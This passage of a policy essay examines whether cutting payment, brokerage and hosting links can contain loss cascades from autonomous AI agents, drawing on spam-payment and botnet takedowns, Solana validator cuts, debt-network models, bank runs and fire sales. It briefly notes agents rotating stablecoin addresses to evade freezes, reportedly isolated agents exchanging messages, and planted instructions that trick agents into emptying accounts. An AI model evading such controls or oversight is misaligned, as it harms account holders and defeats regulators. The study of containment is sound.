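Some of these tactics hurt the sellers. One seller demanded photo identification from new customers to keep out undercover buyers, and a spammer working for it said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards apparently had little success, because their customers wanted to pay by card. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) concludes that interfering with payments can also limit paid services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

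For AI agents, an account at a regulated exchange is much like a spam seller's bank account, because replacing it involves paperwork and checks. A stablecoin address is more like a web address, which is easy to replace. If creating a new stablecoin address takes ten seconds and an issuer freezes each one after an hour, the agent is without an address less than 1% of the time. It also loses the use of any tokens at the frozen address, but an agent that moves its money often may not leave much there.

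The purpose also differs, because brand owners wanted to make a business unprofitable and could take months to do it. An agent that has to sell assets to repay a loan will keep selling even if selling becomes less profitable, and the losses may all have crossed before anyone files a second complaint.

### Two hosting companies

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California. Some of its customers controlled botnets, networks of infected computers that take orders remotely. These botnets sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus had been warning about McColo for several years, and complaints to the company had achieved nothing.

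The journalist Brian Krebs spent months collecting evidence, then took it to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. The companies themselves decided to disconnect it and did so on 11 November 2008, within a day or two of hearing from him, as Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reports.

Spamhaus estimated in *Another one bytes the dust* that attempts to deliver spam immediately fell by about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some organisations counted only what got past their first filters. Clayton (2009) confirmed the fall in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, using seven weeks of data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider rejected as many as 900,000 emails to nonexistent addresses on some days before the cut, and about 50,000 a day afterwards.

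Clayton also found that blocking known spam computers, which had caught many of the emails from McColo's botnets, caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. Similarly, if banks shut out the AI agents that are easiest to recognise, their detection methods may work less well on the rest. A fall in alarms would then overstate how much the cut had achieved.

Four days after the cut, McColo found a reseller who connected it to another network, and the infected computers began sending spam again. That network cancelled the connection within hours, but the botnets' owners were already moving some of their control servers to Russia. Martin reports from Google's figures that spam began to rise after two weeks and was back at its old level after four months. Google's researchers thought spammers were also changing their methods, for instance by building botnets that were harder to disrupt and sent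 less spam each. Many of McColo's control servers had come from Intercage, another hosting company, which had gone offline a month before the cut.

McColo is probably a favourable case for cutting links. The infected computers kept running after the disconnection, but they could do little without commands, so removing one link left machines all over the world mostly idle. A self-hosted AI agent that loses contact with its owner, however, can carry on with its last task.

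The German cloud company Hetzner made a different sort of cut in November 2022, when it blocked customers who ran validators for the Solana blockchain. Validators are computers that check new transactions and vote on them. Each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and others have pledged to it. Hetzner's terms of service prohibited cryptocurrency activity, according to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*. CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* (2022) reported that the company told one validator's operator to remove all Solana activity.

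More than 1,000 validators, holding about a fifth of the total stake, went offline within hours. Solana kept running on machines outside Hetzner, because stopping it would have required the loss of about a third of the stake. According to the Solana Foundation (2023), nearly all the validators were back within days at other data centres, and almost all the stake was back within weeks. The foundation promotes Solana and has an interest in making it look resilient, but The Block also found the network unaffected at the time.

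Hetzner had halted these validators only on its own machines. Their owners still had the software and could start it elsewhere. An AI agent's owner could do the same with an open-weight model, although fewer hosting companies could supply the hardware for the largest models, and they might ask what the hardware is for.

Several hosting companies acting together could have had a much greater effect. By the foundation's count in early 2023, the three largest hosting networks together held more than a third of the stake, enough to stop the chain if all three cut it off. Stopping it would also have kept everyone else from using Solana.

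### How the times compare

| Cascade or cut | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Cascade: Spanish and Portuguese blackout, from the first disconnections to complete loss of power | 32 seconds |
| Cut: Hetzner's removal of the Solana validators | Hours |
| Cascade: spread of the Code-Red worm to almost 360,000 machines | 14 hours |
| Cut: disconnection of McColo, after Krebs contacted its providers | 1–2 days |
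| Cut: closure of a spam seller's card account, after a complaint | Usually under 30 days |

These times leave out most of the work of finding the target. Krebs had spent several months on that work for McColo. Hetzner needed hardly any investigation because it was enforcing a rule against a type of software on its own machines. It blocked all the Solana validators there at once.

None of the cascades in the table involved AI agents, and a chain of defaults could be much slower. If a cascade starts with one failure and doubles steadily, it reaches most of a network of 10,000 agents after about 13 doublings. With one doubling a day, regulators have almost two weeks, and a cut as fast as McColo's would come when only a few agents had failed. With one doubling a minute, they have 13 minutes, which is too short for any cut that depends on a journalist, a complaint or a court order.

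A regulator who already has a list of the accounts, as the grid operators had of their lines, can save most of this time.

### Links that nobody has listed

Critics of cutting links can reply that no such list will ever be complete. Each firm that sells data, software or computing power to agents adds a point of exchange, and many firms will not know that their customer is an agent. Gong describes chains in which one agent relies on an outside model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, each of which depends on further suppliers. Agents can also pay for such services in stablecoins over the ordinary web, using a system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

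Nobody is clearly responsible for keeping the list, either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort agents by who governs them. A company can control all the agents inside its own systems, and several companies can agree on rules for a shared market. On the open internet, agents can meet with no central authority, and a company that deployed one of them can't apply the controls itself. Reid and colleagues find that no existing actor is responsible for some of the resulting risks.

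Even people who try to isolate agents can miss a link. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages.

How much a missing link matters depends on the kind of harm. For financial losses, a list of links covering 90% of the traffic can be good enough if cascades beyond the cut die out by themselves, but not if the branching ratio there is above 1.

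An agent can do some kinds of harm without any of the three interfaces. On the open internet, it can break into a computer or persuade somebody to do something dangerous without a brokerage account, a bank or a cloud contract. It may not have to pay for computing power, since botnets have long run on other people's infected machines. Closing the interfaces might leave such an agent with less money, but it would not stop an attack in progress.

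Hacking and persuasion can therefore cause harm outside without going through the three interfaces. The claim that harm must pass through them is more plausible for unpaid debts and failed trades, where money or orders have to move through an account. The case for cutting links should be limited to those losses, and other losses would need a different defense, such as better computer security.

### Delays set up in advance

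Supporters of cutting links have a good answer to the concern that losses may spread before the links are cut. Regulators can require delays and rate limits at each interface in advance, which can slow the losses and leave more time to make the cut.

The banks that served spam sellers already had something like this. McCoy and colleagues explain that these banks commonly held back 10% of a risky shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers demanded their money back. A shop taking $1 million a month would have between $300,000 and $600,000 held at any time. When a complaint arrived weeks after a sale, the bank still had money to cover refunds and fines. In many cases, a seller who lost a bank probably lost over $1 million. Thirty days was fast enough because the bank held some of the money for longer than that.

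A delay and a rate limit do different things. Suppose a group of agents asks a stablecoin issuer for $1 million in dollars in the first hour of a cascade, and the amount doubles every hour. The issuer needs some hours to identify the group, and then it cancels every payout that it has not yet made. This is how much money leaves before that:

| Rule for payouts | Issuer acts after 10 hours | Issuer acts after 15 hours |
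|---|---|---|
| None | $1,023 million | $32,767 million |
| Each waits six hours | $15 million | $511 million |
| No more than $10 million an hour in total | $75 million | $125 million |
| Both | $15 million | $65 million |

The delay is the better rule if the issuer acts quickly. It lets nothing out for the first six hours, but after that payouts grow as fast as they would have without it. The limit lets some money out from the start, but the total then rises by $10 million an hour however fast the requests grow, so it is safer when nobody knows how long the investigation will take. Using both rules works at least as well as using either alone.

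A limit on each account would be easier to accept, but an owner could avoid it by opening more accounts. This is easy with stablecoin addresses and harder with brokerage accounts, which require identity checks. Opening more accounts would not avoid a limit on an issuer's total payouts, but ordinary customers would have to wait in the same queue, and they may rush to withdraw early if they expect the limit to be reached. An issuer could exempt customers it has already identified, so the limit would apply mainly to new and anonymous addresses.

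These rules would have to be compulsory. Otherwise, customers could move to an exchange that pays at once, and the agents most likely to cause trouble may be among the first to leave. Foreign exchanges and issuers would have to follow the rules too, or the money would leave through them.

Delays also can't stop everything that moves quickly. An issuer can hold back a dollar payout, but not a trade between two agents in a DeFi market or the resulting price. The extra hours help only if somebody can identify the accounts in that time. A six-hour delay would have made little difference against McColo's customers, because the investigation took months. Such a delay would help a great deal if exchanges and issuers already recorded which accounts agents use and had agreed who may order them closed.

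## Does cutting a link cause losses of its own?

Even if exchanges and issuers kept those records, and a regulator could close every account in the remainder within a minute, some people outside would still lose money because the cut would block payments owed to them. A travel ban doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't make anybody ill.

Cutting a link can cause losses of its own because most financial links are claims, meaning rights to receive money. If an exchange has lent to a group of agents, closing its interface to them stops it from lending them more, which is the purpose of the cut. But it also stops the agents from repaying what they already owe, and the exchange may need that money to pay its own debts the same day.

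### Frozen claims

Economists often work out who ends up unpaid with a model that Eisenberg and Noe published in 2001. It starts from a list of debts and the cash that each firm has from elsewhere. According to the review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), no firm pays more than it owes or more than it has, and each repays as much as it can. A firm that can't pay in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to their claims. Firm i therefore pays

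p(i) = the smaller of d(i) and e(i) + r(i),

where d(i) is its total debt, e(i) is its cash from elsewhere, and r(i) is what the other firms pay it.

What a firm receives depends on what others pay, so the model solves for all the payments at once. Suppose firm A has $4 million in cash and owes firm B $10 million. B has no cash, and owes $5 million to A and $5 million to a bank. If B paid A in full, A would have $9 million and would pass all of it to B. But B would then have only $9 million to cover debts of $10 million, so it would pay A $4.5 million, and A could pay less in turn. Repeating the calculation brings the payments down until each firm pays $8 million. The bank receives $4 million of B's payment and loses $1 million. If a regulator froze payments between A and B, the bank would receive nothing, although A would still have its $4 million.

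The same thing can happen at an interface. For example, a gateway has claims of $10 million on the remainder and owes $9 million to a bank. The bank has equity (assets minus debts) of $5 million.

| The gateway's claims | Gateway pays the bank now | Bank's loss | Bank's remaining equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 30% of their value | $7 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Are frozen | Nothing | $9 million | None: it is $4 million short |
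| Are frozen, but a central bank lends the gateway $7 million against them | $7 million | $2 million | $3 million |

The agents have caused a $3 million loss. The gateway's capital absorbs $1 million, and the bank absorbs the other $2 million. The bank would have survived that loss, but the freeze causes it to fail.

The bank loses the full $9 million because the model has only one payment date, so a claim that nobody can collect by then counts as worthless. A real bank might still value the debt at $7 million, and it would survive if it could wait. But its depositors may want their money that day, especially once they hear that the gateway has stopped paying.

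The central bank's loan replaces the cash that the freeze delays. If the claims pay $7 million when the interface reopens, the gateway can repay the loan. If they pay only $4 million, the central bank loses $3 million. It could take less risk by lending $5 million, which would leave the bank with a temporary loss of $4 million and equity of $1 million.

Eisenberg and Noe's model leaves out the costs of bankruptcy. Rogers and Veraart added these costs in 2013, according to *Computation of systemic risk measures* (2019). If bankruptcy used up a fifth of the gateway's assets, for instance through legal fees and hurried sales, claims worth $7 million would bring the bank only $5.6 million. So a freeze that bankrupts a gateway can make part of the loss permanent, even if the regulator lifts the freeze the next day.

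A regulator could avoid much of this damage by blocking new lending to the agents but still allowing repayments. Blocking new lending provides most of the protection, and the gateway would still get its $7 million.

One-way cuts have problems too. If the agents have $7 million and owe $1 million to each of ten lenders, the first seven to collect are repaid in full and the last three get nothing. Lenders would therefore hurry to collect, and the agents might have to sell assets quickly to pay them, which would push prices down. An owner could also disguise a withdrawal as a loan repayment. But a regulator could let repayments through to lenders that had registered their loans before the cut, and hold other repayments until someone had checked them.

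### How far losses spread through debts

The gateway in the example is unusually dangerous because it has little capital and owes all its debts to one bank. Most firms are less able to bring down others just by failing to pay them.

Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, worked out limits on this kind of spread without a full map of who owes what to whom. They used the size of each institution's assets, its borrowing relative to its capital, and the share of its debts owed to other financial institutions.

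If all the gateway's claims became worthless, it would lose $10 million and absorb $1 million itself, so it could pass on at most $9 million. It could not bring down a bank, or a whole group of banks, with more than $9 million of equity in total. If it owed only a third of its debts to banks and the rest to ordinary customers, it could pass on at most $3 million to the banks. The bank with $5 million of equity would then survive even a permanent freeze, though the customers would lose up to $6 million.

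In their earlier working paper, Glasserman and Young call contagion weak if it is no more likely to make firms default than independent shocks that hit each firm directly. By this standard, contagion through debts is weak in a wide range of cases. It is most serious when institutions differ greatly in size and the first to fail has borrowed heavily, mainly from other financial institutions. A large stablecoin issuer or exchange that lent borrowed money to agents could fit this description, but a broker that only passes on customers' orders would not.

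Glasserman and Young note that bankruptcy costs can make the losses much larger, as can falls in the value of debts when a borrower weakens or people lose confidence in it. A freeze has a similar effect, and in the example it multiplied the bank's loss by more than four. If unpaid debts usually cause small losses, a regulator should be reluctant to freeze debts to prevent those losses. The case for a freeze is stronger when the agents are borrowing more every hour, because the claims on them are still growing.

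Dividing a loss among more lenders can also keep each of them solvent if the loss is small enough. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that dense links absorb small shocks but spread large ones. In their model, a shock is large if it exceeds roughly the spare capital of the whole system.

To see why, suppose there are ten banks with $1 billion of spare capital each, and one of them suffers a loss. It absorbs what it can and passes on the rest to the banks that have lent to it, which do the same. Assume that the debts between the banks are large enough to carry the whole loss. This is how many banks fail:

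| Links between the ten banks | Loss of $5.5 billion | Loss of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank has borrowed from one other, in a ring | 5 | 10 |
| Every bank has borrowed equally from every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal links inside each | 5 | 5 |

With the smaller loss, the first bank passes on $4.5 billion. If nine lenders share it, each loses $500 million and survives, but if only four do, each loses over $1.1 billion and fails. The larger loss exceeds the combined capital of all ten banks, so the only way to save any of them is to keep some from sharing it.

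With AI agents, the effect of a cut depends heavily on the size of the loss relative to outside lenders' capital. A few thousand agents with small debts would probably do less damage if many lenders shared the loss than if a cut concentrated it on one gateway. If the agents owed more than the lenders could absorb together, dividing the lenders into separate groups would protect some of them, but only if the groups were already separate before the crisis. Blocking payments between two groups of banks during a crisis doesn't remove the debts between them, and may add unpaid claims to the original loss.

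### Leaving before the cut

The prospect of cutting a link can also do damage before anyone cuts it. People who expect a regulator to freeze a gateway have a reason to withdraw their money first, and those withdrawals may cause the failure that the freeze was meant to contain.

Suppose a gateway has no capital of its own and owes its customers $100 million, but has lost $3 million of their money. If all the customers stay, each loses 3%. If customers with $60 million leave and get all their money back, the others bear the whole loss, which is 7.5% of their money. If customers with $80 million leave, the others lose 15%. Each departure therefore gives the remaining customers a stronger reason to leave, even if none of them thinks the gateway will lose any more.

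American money market funds had a version of this problem in March 2020. These funds lend investors' money for short periods, and investors treat them much like bank accounts. Some of them, called prime funds, lend to companies and banks. Under rules that took effect in 2016, a prime fund's board could stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2% on them, if less than 30% of the fund's assets could be turned into cash within a week. Funds published this percentage every day, so investors could see how close it was to 30%.

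Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that these restrictions made the run on prime funds worse. Withdrawals accelerated as funds got closer to the 30% threshold. Prime funds for institutions lost about $100 billion, or 30% of their assets, in two weeks, according to a December 2020 report by the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets. No fund stopped withdrawals. Some investors would presumably have left even without a gate, since a fund that is short of cash is worrying. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission found the problem serious enough to abolish these gates in 2023.

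People and companies took part in the March 2020 run, and the next one may involve software. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) summarise their experiments from the European Central Bank working paper *Ex Machina*. They had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a simulated mutual fund. If the economy was weak enough, the fund would fail whatever the investors did. If it was strong enough, the fund could survive even if everyone left. In between, the fund would survive if they stayed and fail if they all left.

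Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program scores each possible action and adjusts the score based on the result. All of these investors withdrew, even when the economy was strong enough for the fund to survive. Staying sometimes paid nothing because the fund defaulted, while leaving always paid a small amount. After a few defaults, the programs gave staying a low score and stopped trying it, so they had little chance to learn that it was often better.

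Other investors used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. These investors never withdrew when the economy was strong. When the economy was in the middle range, their decisions were hard to predict, because identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' beliefs became more similar and they tended to act together. The Q-learning investors didn't respond to this information.

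The experiments didn't include a regulator who might freeze the fund. A Q-learning agent that had lost access to its money in an earlier freeze would presumably learn to leave early, because the freeze would add another bad outcome from staying. Language models might be less likely to leave if they had good evidence that a gateway was sound, but a rumour of a coming cut could give them a shared reason to leave. Anand and colleagues say that their framework also applies to bank runs and stablecoin runs, but the framework is a simplified game, and real agents may have other instructions. A regulator would need to know which kind of agent a gateway's customers use. According to Mint, the researchers want regulators to understand which AI tools trading rooms are using.

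Agents can also make it cheaper for customers to move their money. Moving is worthwhile when the expected loss from a freeze exceeds the cost of moving. If a freeze would cost a customer $200 and moving the money takes $2 worth of time, moving is worthwhile once the chance of a freeze exceeds 1%. If an agent can move the money for two cents, that threshold falls to 0.01%. The agent may therefore react to rumours that the customer would have ignored.

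In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that even legitimate agents acting for bank customers could speed up runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). An agent might notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move a deposit at once. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026). That would leave less time to cut links or arrange a loan for the bank. Barr was giving his personal view of a risk, not describing an actual run.

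Banking experts disagree about how soon this could matter. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. That is probably right for most household accounts, since customers have to give an agent access before it can move anything. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may move faster, because their agents can already control an address directly. Holders of the stablecoin USDC rushed to sell it in March 2023 without needing AI agents.

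### Herstatt and Lehman

Two bank failures show how much damage a badly timed cut can do. In both, the bank was already failing, and the timing determined who else lost money.

Herstatt was a bank in Cologne that traded heavily in foreign currencies. On 26 June 1974, the German authorities withdrew its licence and closed it after the day's payments in Germany had finished, when it was still morning in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche marks that day and expected dollars in New York in return. Herstatt's American bank stopped making payments from Herstatt's account, so those banks did not receive the dollars.

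The banks had agreed to swap currencies with Herstatt and expected to be exposed only for the few hours between the two payments. Other banks then became afraid to pay first, and over the next three days payments through New York's main system for such transfers fell by an estimated 60%.

The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose a customer outside the remainder sells tokens to an agent for $1 million. The customer sends the tokens at noon, and the agent's bank is due to send the dollars at one o'clock. If a regulator freezes the agent's bank account at half past twelve, the agent has the tokens but the customer hasn't been paid. The cut would have increased losses outside the remainder, and other customers would learn not to send anything before they receive payment.

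Since 2002, the institution CLS has reduced this risk in currency trading by completing both payments or neither. Programs on a blockchain can do the same when two people swap one token for another. They can't guarantee a dollar payment from an ordinary bank account, so a trade that crosses the interface still needs a gateway to hold one side until the other arrives. A regulator could also let trades that started before the cut finish, provided the gateway could identify them.

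Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. It had more than 900,000 derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. American bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from individually seizing a bankrupt firm's assets, but it largely exempted derivatives. The firms on the other side could end their contracts immediately, and most did within weeks.

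Each of these firms had good reason to end its contracts with Lehman. A fund that had paid Lehman for protection against rising interest rates could no longer rely on that protection and had to buy it elsewhere. But thousands of firms were doing the same in a falling market, which made replacements expensive. The firms charged Lehman's estate for the extra cost, leaving less for other creditors. Alvarez & Marsal, the company that managed Lehman in bankruptcy, estimated that the hurried filing had destroyed as much as $75 billion, much of it through these terminations. Nobody can properly check this figure, because it depends on how an orderly failure would have gone.

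In response, regulators introduced a delay. Authorities in the United States and the European Union can now take over a failing bank and stop others from ending their contracts with it, usually until the end of the next business day. During that time, the authorities can move the contracts to a healthy company, but the failing bank must still make its payments when they fall due. In 2014, 18 large banks agreed to respect such delays in cross-border contracts.

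Herstatt therefore suggests a rule that AI agents finish trades that are halfway through, and Lehman suggests one that prevents everyone from abandoning a weak firm at once. A delay on ending contracts, like the one after Lehman, would be useful if a gateway got into trouble, since an official could take it over and keep paying its debts. It wouldn't work for the remainder, because nobody can take control of a self-hosted agent whose owner refuses to cooperate. Forcing others to keep their contracts with such an agent would only expose them to further losses.

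### Customers caught by mistake

Cutting a link can also harm people who have nothing to do with the cascade. When Lehman failed, hedge funds that had used its London arm as their broker lost access to securities they kept there, in some cases for years. A regulator trying to stop a cascade of agents could easily freeze the wrong accounts.

Suppose a country has a million bank accounts, of which 1,000 belong to the remainder. Software flags 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Freezing every flagged account would affect 990 accounts belonging to the remainder and 9,990 belonging to lawful customers, so about nine in ten of the freezes would be mistakes. The share of lawful accounts wrongly flagged would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the freezes to be correct.

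Banks already have trouble identifying agents. Barr said large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and couldn't confirm that the agents were genuine or that the customers had agreed. He didn't name the banks or say how often this had happened, Infobae reports. He called for strict identity checks, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent can do. These measures would help a bank tell a customer's authorised agent from an intruder, but wouldn't necessarily show whether an authorised agent was part of a cascade.

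The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, wants to keep agents out of bank accounts for now. It said in a November 2026 blog post that firms don't yet have good enough ways to manage the risks, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. It was mainly worried about fraudsters who plant instructions that trick an agent into emptying an account. A ban would mean that fewer lawful customers depend on agents when a link is cut. Banks also have a commercial reason to favour a ban, because it would protect them from customers whose agents look for better interest rates. Some customers would probably give their agents their passwords anyway, which would make the agents harder to spot.

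A regulator can reduce the harm from mistaken freezes by freezing accounts only partly. In the example above, letting every frozen account pay out $500 a day would cover food and some bills for the 9,990 lawful customers. The other 990 accounts could together move at most $495,000 a day. Whether that outflow is acceptable depends on the branching ratio outside the freeze. Customers would also need a quick way to prove who they are, and a rule about who compensates them if the bank was wrong.

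### Making a cut cheaper

Defenders of cutting links can answer that most of these losses are avoidable. The bank in the gateway example failed because it had a claim of $9 million and only $5 million of equity. International banking rules limit what a large bank can risk on one borrower, generally to a quarter of its core capital. If all of the bank's equity counted as core capital, it could have lent the gateway only $1.25 million. To borrow $9 million, the gateway would have needed at least eight such banks, and each would survive a complete freeze.

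This answer is persuasive for a single gateway but weaker for several. A bank that had lent up to the limit to five gateways would have claims of $6.25 million on them. If a regulator froze all five at once and none could pay, the bank would fail even though it had kept within the limit for each. The rules do require banks to add up their claims on borrowers that depend on each other financially, but a bank may not know that five gateways have all lent to the same agents. Regulators who plan to cut many links at once would need to limit each bank's total claims on the gateways involved.

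Telling people the rules in advance also helps, but the choice of rule matters. In March 2020, investors could watch a published number approach the point at which they might lose access to their money. It would be safer to publish which payments still go through after a cut, how much each account can withdraw, and how quickly someone reviews mistakes. A customer who knows that a freeze will last one day and still allow rent payments has less reason to run.

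The six-hour delay from the earlier stablecoin example can weaken the incentive further, since a cut would cancel any withdrawal requested in the last few minutes. Some customers would then leave earlier, at the first weak rumour. The delay therefore works best with a credible promise that sound customers will get their money back soon.

Such a promise may need a lender to back it. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve lent to banks so that they could buy assets from money market funds, which gave the funds cash to pay investors. Li and colleagues found that this lending stopped the run on prime funds. This is the best evidence that the central bank in the gateway example could do its job. However, the Federal Reserve was supporting a familiar type of fund whose assets it could value. Loans to self-hosted agents would be harder to value, especially during a cascade.

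A central bank also can't always lend to the firm that needs the money. Many gateways are not banks, and the Federal Reserve can lend to such firms only in unusual and urgent circumstances, with the Treasury Secretary's approval. It could instead lend to the gateway's bank against the bank's other assets. The bank would then have cash to pay its depositors while it waited for the agents to pay, but the loan wouldn't cover its loss if they never did. Gateways that expected such help might also lend more to agents. Charging gateways a fee in advance, based on how much they lend to agents, would make them pay for some of that protection and give the central bank a record of the claims before it had to value them.

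## How do losses cross through prices when no payment link remains?

Agents can cause losses by selling assets as well as by failing to pay. If they sell an asset that a bank also owns, the price falls and the bank's holding is worth less, even if the bank has never dealt with an agent. A bank that has borrowed heavily may then have to sell assets too, in what economists call a fire sale, and its selling lowers prices for the next holder.

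*Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes contagion through prices as a network in which each bank is linked only to the assets in its portfolio. Two banks affect each other if they own the same asset, and a regulator can't remove that link by closing an account. Such links are a serious problem for the premise that harm reaches the outside only through interfaces.

### From a $2 billion sale to a $24 billion sale

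In the simplest model, the price falls in proportion to the amount sold:

percentage fall in price = amount sold / market depth.

Suppose an asset's price falls 10% for each $2 billion sold, so its market depth is $20 billion. A bank has $100 billion of assets, including $10 billion of this one, funded by $4 billion of equity and $96 billion of borrowing.

The remainder sells $2 billion of the asset, and the bank loses $1 billion. The bank now has $99 billion of assets and $3 billion of equity, so its assets have gone from 25 times its equity to 33 times. To get back to 25 times, it has to cut its assets to $75 billion by selling $24 billion and using the money to repay debt.

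If the bank sells a little of everything it owns, about $2.2 billion of the sale is in the asset that the agents sold. This pushes that asset's price down by about another 11%, slightly more than the agents' own selling did. These losses don't include any fall in the prices of the other assets the bank sells.

The second fall costs the bank about $0.74 billion on what it still owns, even if it got the old price for what it sold, so each dollar of the first loss leads to another 74 cents of loss. If two identical banks owned the asset, both would sell, the price would fall by about 22%, and each would lose almost $1.50 for every dollar it had lost in the first round. This ratio of second-round to first-round loss works like the branching ratio in an epidemic. It rises from below 1 to above 1 when a second bank owns the same asset, even though neither bank is linked to the other or to the agents.

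A regulator can protect both banks by closing the agents' brokerage accounts before the agents sell. Closing the accounts an hour after the sale prevents none of the later losses, because all the later sales come from banks.

The banks have to sell because of their debt. A pension fund with no debt would also lose $1 billion on a $10 billion holding, but it could wait for the price to recover.

### How much would banks really sell?

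The bank in the example restores its old ratio after any loss, however small. *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2014) makes the same assumption about 90 European banks, using data on their holdings that the EU's banking regulator published in July 2011. It models a 50% fall in the value of the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. In the model, the fall directly costs the banks €381 billion, or 40% of their equity, and the sales that follow cost them a further 245% of their equity, which would bankrupt the industry.

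That figure depends heavily on which assets the banks can sell. When Greenwood and colleagues let the banks sell only government bonds, the further loss dropped to 23% of equity. The banks sold more bonds, but they no longer pushed down the value of mortgages and company loans, which make up most of what other banks own.

There is some evidence that investors worried about these indirect losses. Among 49 listed banks, those more exposed to other banks' sales in the model had worse share returns between the end of 2009 and July 2011. But this exposure alone explained only 9% of the differences in returns.

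Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, think models of this kind exaggerate fire sales, especially after small losses. They see no clear reason for a bank to rush back to its usual ratio in a crisis, when selling is expensive. In their model, a bank sells only if its assets exceed 33 times its equity, roughly the limit in international banking rules. It then sells enough to get back to just over 31 times, which leaves it some room below the limit.

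The bank in the example ends up at exactly 33 times its equity, so it wouldn't have to sell anything under this rule. It would if the agents sold 10% more:

| What the bank does | Agents sell $2 billion | Agents sell $2.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns to 25 times equity | Sells $24 billion; price falls another 11% | Sells $26.4 billion; price falls another 12% |
| Sells only above 33 times, and returns to 33 | Sells nothing | Sells $3.2 billion; price falls another 1.4% |
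| Sells only above 33 times, and returns to just over 31 | Sells nothing | Sells $8 billion; price falls another 3.6% |

This gives some support to cutting links. If banks have spare room below their limit, blocking only the last part of the agents' sales may prevent any forced selling. Bank regulators could also let banks exceed the limit for a few weeks and recover slowly.

Even with the milder rule, Cont and Schaanning found that fire sales caused more than 35% of total losses in their stress scenarios and cost banks between 20% and 40% of their equity. In one scenario, loans against Spanish property lost 5.5% of their value. HSBC, a British bank, held less than €0.5 billion of these loans and lost about €25 million on them directly. It lost another €2.73 billion because Spanish banks and others sold bonds that it also owned. HSBC could afford this, as it had €87 billion of equity. Santander,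 a Spanish bank with far more of the loans, lost €22 billion through fire sales, about half its equity.

Cont and Schaanning write that such losses "defy limits on counterparty exposures and institutional ring-fencing measures". They also found that many pairs of banks owned no assets in common, but every pair was connected through some third bank, so losses could travel from any bank to any other after two rounds of selling. A bank that owns none of the same assets as the agents is therefore not necessarily safe.

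*Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv* (Pekárek, 2022) gives a similar, later estimate. It used the results of the EU's 2018 stress test and found that fire sales added 69% to banks' losses, so they caused about 41% of the total. It built on Cont and Schaanning's model, so this is not independent confirmation. Models that include only banks may also miss a lot. Finadium reports that researchers at the Bank of England and University College London found that ignoring assets that banks, funds and insurers have in common can severely underestimate the losses.

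### Shared assets and large cascades

In *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012) assumed that banks sell nothing until they go bankrupt and then sell everything. They simulated 10,000 banks that each owned a random selection from 10,000 assets. Every bank had 80% of its money in these assets, 20% in cash, and equity of 4%. The simulation began with a 35% fall in the price of one asset.

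A bank that has split its investments equally between six assets loses 4.7% of its money when one of them falls by 35%, so it fails. With eight assets it loses 3.5% and survives. Owning more assets therefore protects a bank, but it also means the bank shares assets with more of the others. Large cascades happened only when banks owned an intermediate number of assets. When they owned very few, they shared too few for a failure to spread, and when they owned many, each bank could survive a fall in a few of them.

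Near the upper end of this range, large cascades were rare, but almost every bank failed when one occurred. A market in which agents and banks own the same assets could therefore go for years without trouble and still be dangerous. Caccioli and colleagues also found that, for a given number of assets per bank, no large cascade occurred if banks' investments were below a certain multiple of their equity. A limit on borrowing outside the interface could therefore prevent large cascades that cutting links cannot stop.

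Separate accounts and passwords are not enough to isolate segments, because segments whose members borrow money to buy the same token are still linked through the token's price.

### Thin markets and fast sales

The asset in the worked example has a very thin market. Greenwood and colleagues assumed that selling €10 billion of any asset lowers its price by 0.1%. At that rate, the agents' $2 billion sale would have cost the bank about $2 million instead of $1 billion.

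Cont and Schaanning estimated the depth of each market separately, from its trading volume and how much its price usually moves. They found that selling €10 billion over 20 days would lower the price of US government bonds by about 0.002% and that of Portuguese government bonds by about 0.6%. Agents would have to sell enormous amounts of US government bonds to hurt a bank by lowering their price. They could reach that market indirectly, since stablecoin issuers hold US Treasury bills, but the more plausible danger is an asset with few buyers and many owners who have borrowed against it.

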